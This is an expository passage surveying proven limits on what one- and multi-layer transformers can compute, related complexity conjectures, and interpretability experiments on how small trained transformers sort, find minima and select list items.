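0 1   0 0   ? 1   0 1   ?
```

Bob chooses the first token of each pair and makes the third one a question mark. Alice's bits are the second tokens. The input ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the token after the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

Alice and Bob both know the last token, so they can compute its query. For each head, Alice computes the weighted average of the values at her positions and their total weight before normalisation. She sends these numbers to Bob, who combines them with the same quantities for his positions to get the head's output, up to rounding. The length of the message in bits is about the number of heads times the dimension times the precision. If the layer always gives the right answer, this product must therefore be at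 least of order k, where k is about n/2.

The argument holds for any feed-forward layer and any position embeddings. It fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's tokens, so she can't compute her share alone.

For real models, the bound matters only on long inputs. A layer with 64 heads, each with 128 coordinates of 16 bits, has a size of 131,072 by this measure. Even ignoring the constant factor, which weakens the bound, the bound applies only to inputs longer than about 262,000 tokens.

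*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a similar result for function composition. The input lists the values of two functions f and g, and the task is to compute g(f(x)) for a given x. A single layer can't do this reliably when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. The result guarantees only some probability of error, so the layer may still be right much of the time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang et al.) lists recognising correctly nested brackets as another task that a small single layer can't do.

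A harder version of the induction task matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one. In the sequence 7, 3, 9, 4, 3, 5, 7, 3, the most recent earlier 3 is followed by 5, but the earlier pair 7, 3 is followed by 9, so the answer for k = 2 is 9. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are enough for every k. An earlier construction with one head per layer used three.

### Pairs and triples

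Some tasks that seem to involve two selections need only one. In pair matching, each position has to report whether its item and some item in the list add up to a multiple of M. For 7, 3, 9, 4 and M = 10, the 7 and the 3 match each other, while the 9 and the 4 have no partner. In their 2023 paper on sparse averaging, Sanford and colleagues show that one head can do this with the score

cos(2π(x + y)/M) = cos(2πx/M) · cos(2πy/M) − sin(2πx/M) · sin(2πy/M).

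This is a dot product with two coordinates, and it reaches 1 only if x + y is a multiple of M. A third coordinate sets the score of an extra blank token, which the head selects when there is no match. In the example, the highest score other than 1 is 0.81, so the blank token can score 0.9. If the items have the value 1 and the blank token has the value 0, a head with β = 100 outputs nearly 1 for the 7 and the 3, and nearly 0 for the 9 and the 4.

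Pair matching is easy because each item determines the value of its partner. In triple matching, three items have to add up to a multiple of M. With M = 20, for example, 7, 9 and 4 form a triple. Starting from the 7, the value to search for is 4 if the second item is the 9, but 9 if the second item is the 4, so it isn't determined until one of the other two has been selected.

Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer can match triples only if the product of its number of heads, dimension and precision grows at least in proportion to n. As in the bound for sparse averaging, the proof has Alice and Bob find out whether their strings both have a 1 in the same place. For short strings, they can encode the problem with M = 100 and a list whose first item is 1. Alice writes a 1 in place i as 10 + i, Bob writes it as 89 − i, and both write every 0 as the number 1. If both have a 1 in the third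 place, the list contains 13 and 86, and 1 + 13 + 86 = 100. If they have no 1 in the same place, the first item belongs to no triple. Alice can summarise her half of the list for each head just as in the induction task, so the known bound on communication limits how small the layer can be.

A second layer solves the induction task but may not help much with matching triples. After one layer, a position can hold one possible partner, but there are n candidates and the right one is unknown. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that any transformer that matches triples needs a depth, width, dimension or precision that grows like some power of n. They give a heuristic argument for this but no proof.

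Extra information can make triples easy. If the three items must lie within K positions of each other, a single layer can copy the whole neighbourhood to each position and check it with the feed-forward layer, using a dimension that grows in proportion to K. If the items' coordinates split the task into two separate pair matches, two layers with one head each are enough. Sanford and colleagues suggest that language usually provides such hints, since a subject, verb and object tend to be close together. Without such hints, attention can instead score every triple of positions, but this takes n³ scores instead of n².

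### The smallest value over all pairs

A search over all pairs becomes easier if each position first finds its own best partner. Consider four unit vectors that point in the directions 0°, 100°, 200° and 290°, and suppose we want the pair that is closest to pointing in opposite directions. In the first layer, each vector finds the one most nearly opposite to it:

| Vector | Best partner | Angle between them |
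|---|---|---|
| 0° | 200° | 160° |
| 100° | 290° | 170° |
| 200° | 0° | 160° |
| 290° | 100° | 170° |

The second layer then only has to find the largest of four angles. This replaces one search over n² pairs with two successive searches over n items.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove that this can save an enormous number of parameters. Their target is the smallest value of 2(1 + x·y) over all pairs of vectors x and y in the list. Two layers with one head each and six coordinates per head can reach an error of ε with about 1/ε parameters, whatever the length of the list. A single layer with H heads of dimension m needs at least on the order of 1/ε^k parameters, where

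k = (n − 2H) / (H(m + 1) + 1) − 1.

For a list of 1,000 vectors and one head with six coordinates, k is about 124. Halving the error then multiplies the lower bound by 2¹²⁴, while the two-layer network only has to double in size. But like these researchers' earlier bound on the number of heads, this one needs longer lists when layers are wider. With eight heads of 64 coordinates, k is only 0.9 for 1,000 vectors, so the bound no longer shows any advantage for two layers. With the same heads and 100,000 vectors, k is 191.

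Yu and colleagues also show that a softmax head is good at retrieving only the highest-scoring item. To retrieve the k-th highest-scoring of n items to within an error of ε, using a head with m coordinates, the feed-forward part needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^c parameters, where c = (n − k − 1)/(m + 1) − 1. This bound applies when k is at least 2 and much smaller than n. For the second-highest score among 1,000 items and a head with 64 coordinates, c is about 14, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 20,000. This is why the constructions for successor queries change the scores at each step so that the desired item always has the highest score.

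Yu and colleagues turn these results into a method for estimating what a deeper network can do. For each position, they track which input items it has information about. After a typical layer, a position keeps the information it had and gains the information that each head's top-scoring position had. This simplifies what softmax does, but their experiments give it some support. In two-layer models, training reduced the error in recovering the top-scoring item from a position's vector to as little as 8% of what it was before training.

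### Choosing the next node in a graph search

A path search has to make many selections that depend on earlier ones. In depth-first search, the model starts at one node of a graph and repeatedly moves along an edge to an unvisited node, called a child. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries another branch. The input lists the edges, each as a source followed by a target, and the model writes one node at a time.

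Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a single layer has trouble even with choosing the next child. In the simplest case, only one edge leaves the current node. For example, with the edges 7→3, 3→9 and 9→4, the child of 3 is 9. Choosing the child is then much like the induction task, because the model has to find the 3 that is the source of an edge and return the token after it.

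The lower bound uses the same conversation between Alice and Bob, but fits many bits into a small graph. Alice's bits are arranged in a square grid with m rows and m columns, one bit per cell. Each cell becomes an edge whose source records the row and whose target records the column and the bit, which takes m nodes for the rows and 2m for the combinations of column and bit. Bob selects a cell by changing the source of its edge to one additional node, which is also the current node at the end of the input. The layer then has to return a target that reveals Alice's bit. A graph with 1,000 nodes can hold a 333-by-333 grid, or 110,889 bits.

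For a graph with N nodes, the number of heads times the width times the precision must therefore be of order N² in one layer. With two layers, order N log N is enough for the entire search. The first layer copies each edge's source to the position of its target, and the second searches for an edge that starts at the current node and ends at an unvisited one. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, the size is a million with one layer and ten thousand with two. The two-layer size can't be much smaller, because a model needs at least N bits to distinguish all possible sets of visited nodes.

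The size in these results measures how many bits an attention layer can bring to one position, not parameter count or running time. Ma and Sojoudi point out that the weight matrices have order N² entries in both cases, and that a graph with many edges already takes order N² tokens to describe. They provide computer-checked proofs of all their theoretical results.

More layers let the model look farther ahead before it chooses a child. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check whether the goal is reachable within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten. A longer look-ahead doesn't guarantee a shorter search, since the goal may still be beyond it.

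### Following many pointers

The look-ahead grows this quickly because each position can combine its own result with that of another position. The same idea lets a transformer follow k pointers in about log₂ k layers. The ranks of 7, 3, 9, 4 are 2, 0, 3, 1, and we can read them as pointers between the indices 0 to 3. Index 0 points to 2, which points to 3, which points to 1. In each layer, every position looks up the position it currently points to and copies that position's pointer:

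| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| After two steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After four steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each layer doubles the number of steps, so about 20 layers can follow a million pointers. If the number of steps, k, isn't a power of two, a second head can combine the rows. For example, three steps from index 0 are two steps to index 3 and then one more to index 1.

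It is unclear whether fewer layers would be enough. Sanford and colleagues proved in another 2024 paper that small transformers need at least order log k layers for a version of the induction task with k successive lookups, but their proof assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is about many computers, each with limited memory, that work in parallel to determine whether a graph is one cycle or two cycles of half the length. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so looking at a small part of the graph isn't enough to tell them apart. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds of communication the computers need must grow logarithmically with the graph's size.

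### What is known about several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first lower bound for more than one layer that doesn't rely on such a conjecture. It applies to decoders, which are transformers with a causal mask. The task is to compose L functions, each of which takes the previous function's result and a new piece of a query. The input lists the functions in reverse order, followed by the query.

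This order prevents the model from using the doubling trick. To combine two functions in advance, their positions would need the pieces of the query that connect them, but those pieces come later and the mask hides them. So the last position has to apply the functions one after another. An encoder has no mask, so it can use doubling and needs only about log L layers.

Chen and colleagues prove that L layers can't solve the task if the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)). With L + 1 layers, a size that grows like a power of log n is enough. One layer is also enough if the model can write L intermediate tokens.

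The proof treats each function as a player. Later players can send questions to earlier ones and keep the answers. Earlier players can't remember the questions, because in a decoder no information flows backwards. For each layer in turn, the proof finds a large set of possible earlier functions that all send the same messages to the later players. After L layers, the transformer still can't distinguish some of these functions, even though their correct outputs differ, so it must be wrong on at least one of them.

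The bound is extremely weak at realistic lengths. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so with a million tokens the theorem rules out only transformers of size 1.06 or less, which is smaller than any real transformer. Ruling out a two-layer transformer of size 1,000 would require an input of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens. The theorem shows that the required size grows like a power of n, but it is little help in determining which models can compose functions in practice.

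Similar bounds for encoders would be much harder to prove. Chen and colleagues show that such bounds would imply lower bounds for threshold circuits that researchers have been unable to prove for decades. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that each gate in these circuits computes a symmetric function, and that the usual method of fixing most of the input at random doesn't work on such functions.

### Which bounds depend on unproved assumptions

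| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| One layer needs a size of order n for the induction task and for triples | Nothing |
| One layer needs a size of order N² to choose the next child in a graph | Nothing |
| L layers with a causal mask need a size that grows like a power of n to compose L functions | Nothing |
| Small transformers need order log k layers for k successive lookups | The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
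| Small transformers with several layers can't match triples | Itself a conjecture |
| Computing attention takes about n² steps | The orthogonal vectors conjecture |

The last row is about running time, or how quickly a computer can calculate the output of attention. Until October 2026, it was supported by the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, and each condition involves at most k of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, no method is much faster when k is large: for every ε > 0, there is a k for which 2^((1−ε)n) steps are too few.

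SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The orthogonal vectors problem is to find, among n vectors of 0s and 1s, two that have no 1 in the same place. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps, and the conjecture is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps, for any constant ε > 0, when the vectors have somewhat more than log n coordinates.

An attention head can solve this problem, so a much faster way to compute attention would refute the conjecture. The score is minus the number of positions where both vectors have a 1, so it is 0 for an orthogonal pair and negative for any other. An extra token always scores 0 and has the value 2, while all other positions have the value 1. With a large β, the head outputs about 2 for a vector with no orthogonal partner, and at most about 1.5 for a vector that has one.

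*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends this construction to whole transformers. Each head masks the keys with a different third vector, so a transformer with L layers and H heads per layer can search for orthogonal triples. If SETH or a similar conjecture about triples holds, computing all LH heads together takes about LHn² steps, no faster than computing them one at a time.

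The same reasoning applies to replacements for attention. In 2025, Alman and Yu showed that transformers can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents. They also showed that, assuming a standard conjecture of this kind, no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) steps, so no model that fast can do it, however it is trained.

Then OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's algorithm decides formulas with any fixed k in about

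2^(c · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps for some constant c, ignoring factors that grow only like a power of the formula's size. This is below 2^((1−ε)n) for every ε < 1 once n is large enough. It also refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which even formulas with k = 3 take exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the weaker hypothesis with a separate algorithm, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

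None of this provides a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even though SETH is false. Fortnow makes the same point about all the consequences of the two hypotheses. The lower bounds for attention still hold if we assume the orthogonal vectors conjecture directly, and those for whole transformers hold if we assume the version for triples. But the main theoretical reason to believe these conjectures is gone. The remaining reason is that many people have looked for faster algorithms without success.

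That is weaker evidence than it used to be, because two similar conjectures were refuted in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerned finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a graph. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. People had long believed that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible. The paper's list of refuted hypotheses doesn't include the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

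3SUM closely resembles triple matching, but the new algorithm doesn't affect the results on triples. The one-layer bound doesn't rely on any hypothesis, and the conjecture about deeper transformers never followed from the difficulty of 3SUM, because a small transformer already performs about n² operations, as many as the textbook 3SUM algorithm.

The refutations also have little practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², ignoring constants. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing the refuted conjecture about 3SUM with a weaker one, such as that no algorithm has an exponent below 1.5. A similarly weakened conjecture about orthogonal vectors would still imply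 that no replacement for attention that runs in nearly linear time can find an orthogonal pair.

Saha and colleagues prove one bound that doesn't depend on any of these conjectures. When the embedding dimension is as large as the input length n, computing a transformer takes about as many arithmetic operations as LH separate multiplications of n × n matrices. The proof covers every method that uses only ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. It assumes only that multiplying two such matrices takes more than about n² operations, which is an open question. If about n² operations are enough, the best known lower bound is again LHn², which depends on the conjecture about triples.

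## What small and large trained transformers do

In nearly all the constructions so far, a person chose the weights. Training could find the same weights, different weights that give the same answers, or weights that work only on lists like those in the training data. To find out which, researchers train small transformers on a single task and then alter parts of them.

### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

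In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer and no position embeddings, to sort 16 different whole numbers. The model reads the numbers and a separator, then writes the numbers from smallest to largest. This requires only successor queries, which one attention layer can answer when all items differ, so the task doesn't need the second layer.

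The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained model, kept the feed-forward layers, and counted how many lists the model still sorted correctly. Some models still sorted nearly every list, and the rest sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer instead made every model fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call a model single-stage if it works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it doesn't. The training data came in the same order each time, so only the random initial weights determined whether a model became single-stage or two-stage.

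On random lists of 16 numbers, both groups were almost always right. On longer lists, the two-stage models remained almost perfect, even when the list contained every number in the vocabulary. The single-stage models got worse as the lists grew.

In a single-stage model, the head gives most of its weight to the next item in sorted order, but some goes to slightly larger items. At the training length, about 3.6 items each receive more than 4% of the weight, compared with about 1.5 in each layer of a two-stage model. The feed-forward layers then seem to choose among these candidates. They do more than pick the item with the highest weight, because the model can still write the correct item when another has more weight. On lists eight times as long, the number of candidates rises to 8.7, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage model.

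### Why longer lists are harder

The proposed explanation starts from the gaps between neighbours in the sorted list. Sorting 7, 3, 9, 4 gives 3, 4, 7, 9, with gaps of 1, 3 and 2. For K different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this is about 15 for lists of 16 and about 2 for lists of 128. A list of 16 has about one gap of 1 on average, and in a list of all 256 numbers every gap is 1.

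Small gaps between numbers cause errors in short lists too, as expected if the gaps are the problem. Single-stage models failed to sort 16 consecutive numbers given in random order, while two-stage models sorted them correctly. In a version trained on lists of 32, a list of consecutive numbers should appear about once in 10³⁹ training examples. On such lists, two-stage models still got every item right, while single-stage models got 89% of items right.

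Training on longer lists helps models handle small gaps between numbers but makes them worse at large ones. After training on lists of length 64, even single-stage models handled consecutive numbers perfectly. But each model had a largest gap it could handle, and this limit shrank as the training lists got longer. Two-stage models could usually handle larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

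Two-stage models seem to handle both extremes because their layers specialise. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer, most of these models still predicted the next item correctly if the gap was 1, and failed only at larger gaps. As the gap grows, the first head also puts more of its weight on the separator and on numbers the model has already written, none of which can be the answer.

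A more direct test was to force one head at a time to attend to a chosen wrong item and check whether the model then wrote that item. Redirecting the second head worked almost every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first head, without changing what the second head received, often worked at a gap of 1 but almost never at a gap of 20. Results at a gap of 1 varied a lot between models, and a minority of two-stage models needed the second layer even at that gap.

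The specialisation also helps explain why some two-stage models trained on lists of only four numbers handled long lists much better than others. In the better models, the first head tended to attend more to the input list at a gap of 1 (correlation 0.77).

### A hint from one layer to the next

At ordinary gaps, the two layers seem to work together. The first head attends most to the correct next item about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first head gives the second an upper bound for its search.

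Suppose a model sorting 7, 3, 9, 4 has just written 3. If the first head attends mostly to the 7, that is the wrong item, but it gives the second head an upper limit. The second head then only has to search above 3 and up to 7, where it finds the 4. Its scores need to order values correctly only within that range, not across the whole vocabulary.

To test this, the researchers fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first head to attend to various larger numbers. The number the second head favoured usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and rose with it until levelling off at about 300. When they split the first head's attention among several numbers, the second head followed the smallest. Sorting requires this because the smallest candidate above the current number is the best guess for the next number.

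The hint is still a hypothesis. The experiment shows that the second head responds usefully to the first, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from 86% to 99.5% comes from this response. The pattern also fails when the forced number is very close to the current one, so it can't explain the good performance on very crowded lists. On those lists, the first layer's ability to handle small gaps probably matters more.

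### Steering the outcome

Before training, each layer's weights are random numbers whose typical size is called the initialisation scale. Small changes to this scale determined which solution a model reached. The table shows results for 16 numbers from 1 to 128, with 100 models in each row.

| Scale in layer 1 | Scale in layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
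| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

This is plausibly because the layer with larger initial weights learns faster. If the first layer solves the task before the second has developed any structure, there is no pressure on the second to become useful. However, some models with larger initial weights in the second layer relied too much on that layer and did worse on long lists.

Two-stage models were also more common when the task was harder. Nearly all models were single-stage with 64 possible numbers, and most were two-stage with 512. Wider embeddings made two-stage models less common. With 256 possible numbers, every model was two-stage at a width of 32 and none was at a width of 80. Models seem to learn to use the second layer when neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart with one layer.

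The failure of single-stage models is specific to having one head per layer. When models had two heads per layer, all of them were single-stage and all sorted longer lists. One-layer models with two heads also sorted longer lists. A second head in the same layer can apparently make up for what a single head can't do reliably, just as well as a second layer can. The paper's title is therefore too broad if read as a claim about transformers in general.

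Deeper models gave results closer to the original ones. None of 50 four-layer models with the same initial weight scale in every layer relied on the first attention layer alone. With smaller initial weights in the other three layers, 14 of 50 did, and only those 14 failed on longer lists.

### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

The same researchers trained two-layer models to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Again only some models used the second attention layer, but now the single-stage models, which didn't use it, did better on longer lists.

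Two-stage models make mistakes when many numbers lie close to the minimum, while single-stage models make more mistakes when numbers repeat. If a list contains one copy of the smallest number and n copies of the second-smallest, the smallest gets more weight than all n copies together only if its score is higher by more than ln n. The second layer may help separate the smallest number from the repeated one. But longer lists have more numbers close to the minimum, so they mainly hurt the two-stage models.

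Results on the third task, greedy coin change, were closer to those on sorting. Models that depended more on the second attention layer tended to do better with more coins, but they formed a continuous range instead of two clear groups. Across the three tasks, neither the simpler nor the more complex solution is always better. Gatmiry and colleagues argue that which one is better depends on which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common in longer lists.

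### Turning trained weights into programs

Removing a layer can show that a model needs it, but not what it computes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) turns the weights of a trained model into a readable program in D-RASP, a version of RASP that uses softmax attention.

The vector at each position is a running sum, so the method first splits it into terms according to the route by which the information arrived, and treats each term as a variable. One term might come directly from the item at that position, and another from the items that a head in the first layer averaged. Where possible, a variable has one coordinate for each possible item or position, which makes its contents easy to interpret. Layer normalisation prevents an exact split, so the method replaces it with a fixed linear map, and works only if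 this does not change the model's output much.

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer model with four heads became a 56-line program, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

The second step removes connections that have little effect on the output. Each connection gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces the connection's information with a constant. An optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. For very deep programs, it first prunes whole groups of connections so that it never has to write out all the lines. Both models for finding the most frequent symbol were reduced to the same three-line program, in which a head computes a histogram and the symbol with the largest entry is the answer.

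Finally, the method replaces the remaining matrices and feed-forward layers, where possible, with standard operations such as "the key equals the query". This worked for about a third of the attention comparisons. A person has to interpret the rest by looking at them.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several output tokens, all of the tokens must match. The models were trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and compared with the programs on inputs of up to 150.

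| Type of task | Tasks where the best model handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Other tasks | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic tasks include sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a string that has no repeated symbols. The three failures were copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition. In the five formal languages where a model handled longer strings but decompilation failed, a linear map couldn't replace layer normalisation.

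The pattern in the table may arise because models that fail on long inputs give erratic answers there, which a short program is unlikely to reproduce. To test this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but bad on much longer inputs, and compared each model with its program only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled and three still couldn't. Erratic answers therefore explain part of the pattern, but some models seem to lack a simple program even for the inputs they get right.

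### The sorting program

For sorting, the recovered program has one attention step and one feed-forward step. In simplified notation, it is:

```
scores = select(items, current item)   # highest just above the current item
mix    = aggregate(scores, items)
next   = harden(mix)
```

This is very close to the successor-query construction with hardening added. After the model writes 4 in the running example, the head's output is a mixture of one-hot codes in which the 7 has the most weight, and the feed-forward layer turns that mixture into a clean code for the 7.

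The program also contains the stopping rule that the successor construction lacked. After the model writes 9, no larger item is left. The scores of all the other items are nearly equal, so the attention spreads out and no entry dominates the mixture. The feed-forward layer maps this flat mixture to the end-of-list token.

Huang and colleagues trained ten sorting models of this size with different random seeds. All ten handled longer lists, and decompiling them produced only two different programs, with very similar matrices. These results are much stronger evidence about the mechanism than Weiss and colleagues had in 2021, when they inferred a histogram method from attention patterns alone. The results also show that training can produce a different method from the two-layer rank program that a person would write in RASP.

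These ten models have one layer and one head, like the models that failed on longer lists in the experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, including position embeddings and width, but the training lists are a likely reason for the different results. Huang and colleagues trained on lists of many lengths, up to 50 numbers out of 150, so small gaps between numbers were common. Gatmiry and colleagues mostly trained on lists of exactly 16 numbers out of 128 or more. Their single-stage models did learn to sort consecutive numbers when the training lists were long enough.

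One model's accuracy fits this explanation. The model correctly sorted 97.8% of lists with up to 50 numbers and 100% of longer ones, which suggests that length itself was not the difficulty. With only 150 possible numbers, the longer lists have the smallest gaps, and only the short ones contain very large gaps.

### Proving how accurate a trained model is

For very small models, one can prove a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs, whereas a program that agrees with a model on 90% of inputs gives no guarantee about the rest. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such bounds for 151 models trained to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head, no feed-forward layer, and vectors with 32 coordinates. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

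All of them learned essentially the construction for the maximum described earlier. An item's score rises steadily with its size and hardly depends on its position or on the last item in the list, whose position supplies the query. The head then copies the items it attends to. Copying works poorly for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

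On average, the score rises by 1.24 for each whole number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the one below it. For the list 7, 3, 9, 4, this puts 92% of the weight on the 9 and nearly 8% on the 7. The hardest lists contain one copy of the maximum and three copies of the number just below it. In these lists the maximum gets 53% of the weight, and a fourth copy of the lower number would reduce that to less than half. The learned inverse temperature is just above ln 3, the value at which the maximum would get as much weight as the three copies combined, and below ln 4, so training made the attention about as sharp as lists of four require.

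Each proof is a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The simplest one runs the model on all 16.8 million lists, which gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impossible as lists get longer. The table compares it with shorter proofs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
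| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the learned mechanism to group lists together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row uses the fact that softmax returns a weighted average. For the list 7, 3, 9, 4, we construct other lists that keep the maximum 9 and the last item 4, and fill the other places using only 9, 4 and one of the remaining numbers. If the model is right on all lists of this kind, it must also be right on the original list, because its output there lies between its outputs on the constructed lists.

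The shorter proofs use the fact that larger numbers get steadily higher scores. They consider only the worst case among the smaller numbers instead of checking each one. They also replace the table of scores with a simple approximation and assume that its errors are as harmful as possible. In the actual model, these errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues had no short explanation of why, so the proofs have to allow for the case where the errors all add up.

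The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% therefore measures how much of the models' behaviour the explanation leaves out, not how many hidden mistakes the models make. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually better for models that followed the simple mechanism more closely. They expect the leftover terms to be a serious obstacle in larger models, because worst-case errors compound from one component to the next. Even in this one-layer model, approximating each matrix separately gave an error bound too large to be useful.

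### A proof that training finds the right weights

All these studies examine models after training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* that training itself succeeds for one selection task, sparse averaging with a single request for q of the n vectors in a list.

They analyse gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes all weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest case, each position has a one-hot code and all weights start at zero. The symmetry of the task then keeps the weights in a simple form throughout training. The value matrix stays proportional to one that copies the vectors, and the scores of requested positions exceed all other scores by the same amount, C. Only C and the scale of the copied vectors change.

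Each requested position therefore gets the weight

1 / (q + (n − q)e^(−C)).

C acts as the inverse temperature. It starts at zero, where attention is uniform. The proof shows that C keeps rising, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so the weight on the requested positions approaches 100%. After t steps, the error is roughly proportional to 1/t.

One-hot codes don't extend to longer lists, because new positions would need new coordinates. So Wang and colleagues also consider random sign codes, like those in the lookup constructions. They draw new codes at every training step, so the model can't memorise them and instead learns to compare them. The model needs a width of order d + q log n for vectors with d coordinates, whereas an ordinary fully connected network needs at least nd units in its first layer.

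With the new codes, the proof also covers longer lists. By the formula above, C = 8.8 puts 99% of the weight on three requested positions in a list of 200, and 98% in a list of 400. The weight on the other positions doubles, so the squared error becomes about four times as large. The theorem shows that if the error is ε at length n₁, it is at most of order (n₂/n₁)²ε at length n₂, as long as the codes have enough coordinates for the longer list.

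Experiments confirmed this with models trained on 200 positions and tested on 250 to 400. The error on longer lists approached zero when the models got new codes at each step, but never fell below a certain level when they used one fixed set.

The theorem makes training easier than it is in practice by merging the query and key matrices into one, assuming unlimited examples, and providing a suitable code for each request. More importantly for list algorithms, the request already specifies which positions to select. To learn to find a minimum, a model also has to discover which items are smaller than others, and the theorem doesn't cover that. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a different selection task.

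### Filter heads in a large language model

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) identifies a neat mechanism in large language models for picking out the items in a list that meet a condition. Such a mechanism wasn't guaranteed, because these models learn thousands of tasks at once. The paper mainly studies Llama-70B, which has 80 layers.

Suppose a prompt contains a list of things and then asks for the fruit. In the middle layers, certain heads at the last position attend strongly to the fruit. Researchers saved the queries of these heads and inserted them into a second run, where the prompt had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. When the researchers replaced the queries of 79 such heads together, the model answered with the fruit in 86% of cases.

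The query therefore encodes the condition independently of its original list, while the keys encode what each item is. When the researchers also swapped the keys of two items, the model usually picked the item that received the fruit's key. This is lookup by content, as in the one-hot construction, except that the query matches a category to its members. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query that selected items of either kind, with a success rate of 65%.

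The inserted queries worked nearly as well when the condition was a person's profession (84%), about half the time when it was nationality (50%), and almost never when it was rhyming (4%). So these heads select by meaning rather than applying arbitrary conditions, and other parts of the model must handle rhymes.

The researchers also restricted the heads so that, at the last position, the heads could attend only to the start of the prompt. They tested this on questions that the model normally answers correctly.

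| Task | Heads blocked | Accuracy with filter heads blocked | Accuracy with random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Decide whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model needs these heads to select an item but hardly needs them to count or detect a match. So counting and selecting seem to use partly different mechanisms in a large model, as in the hand-built constructions.

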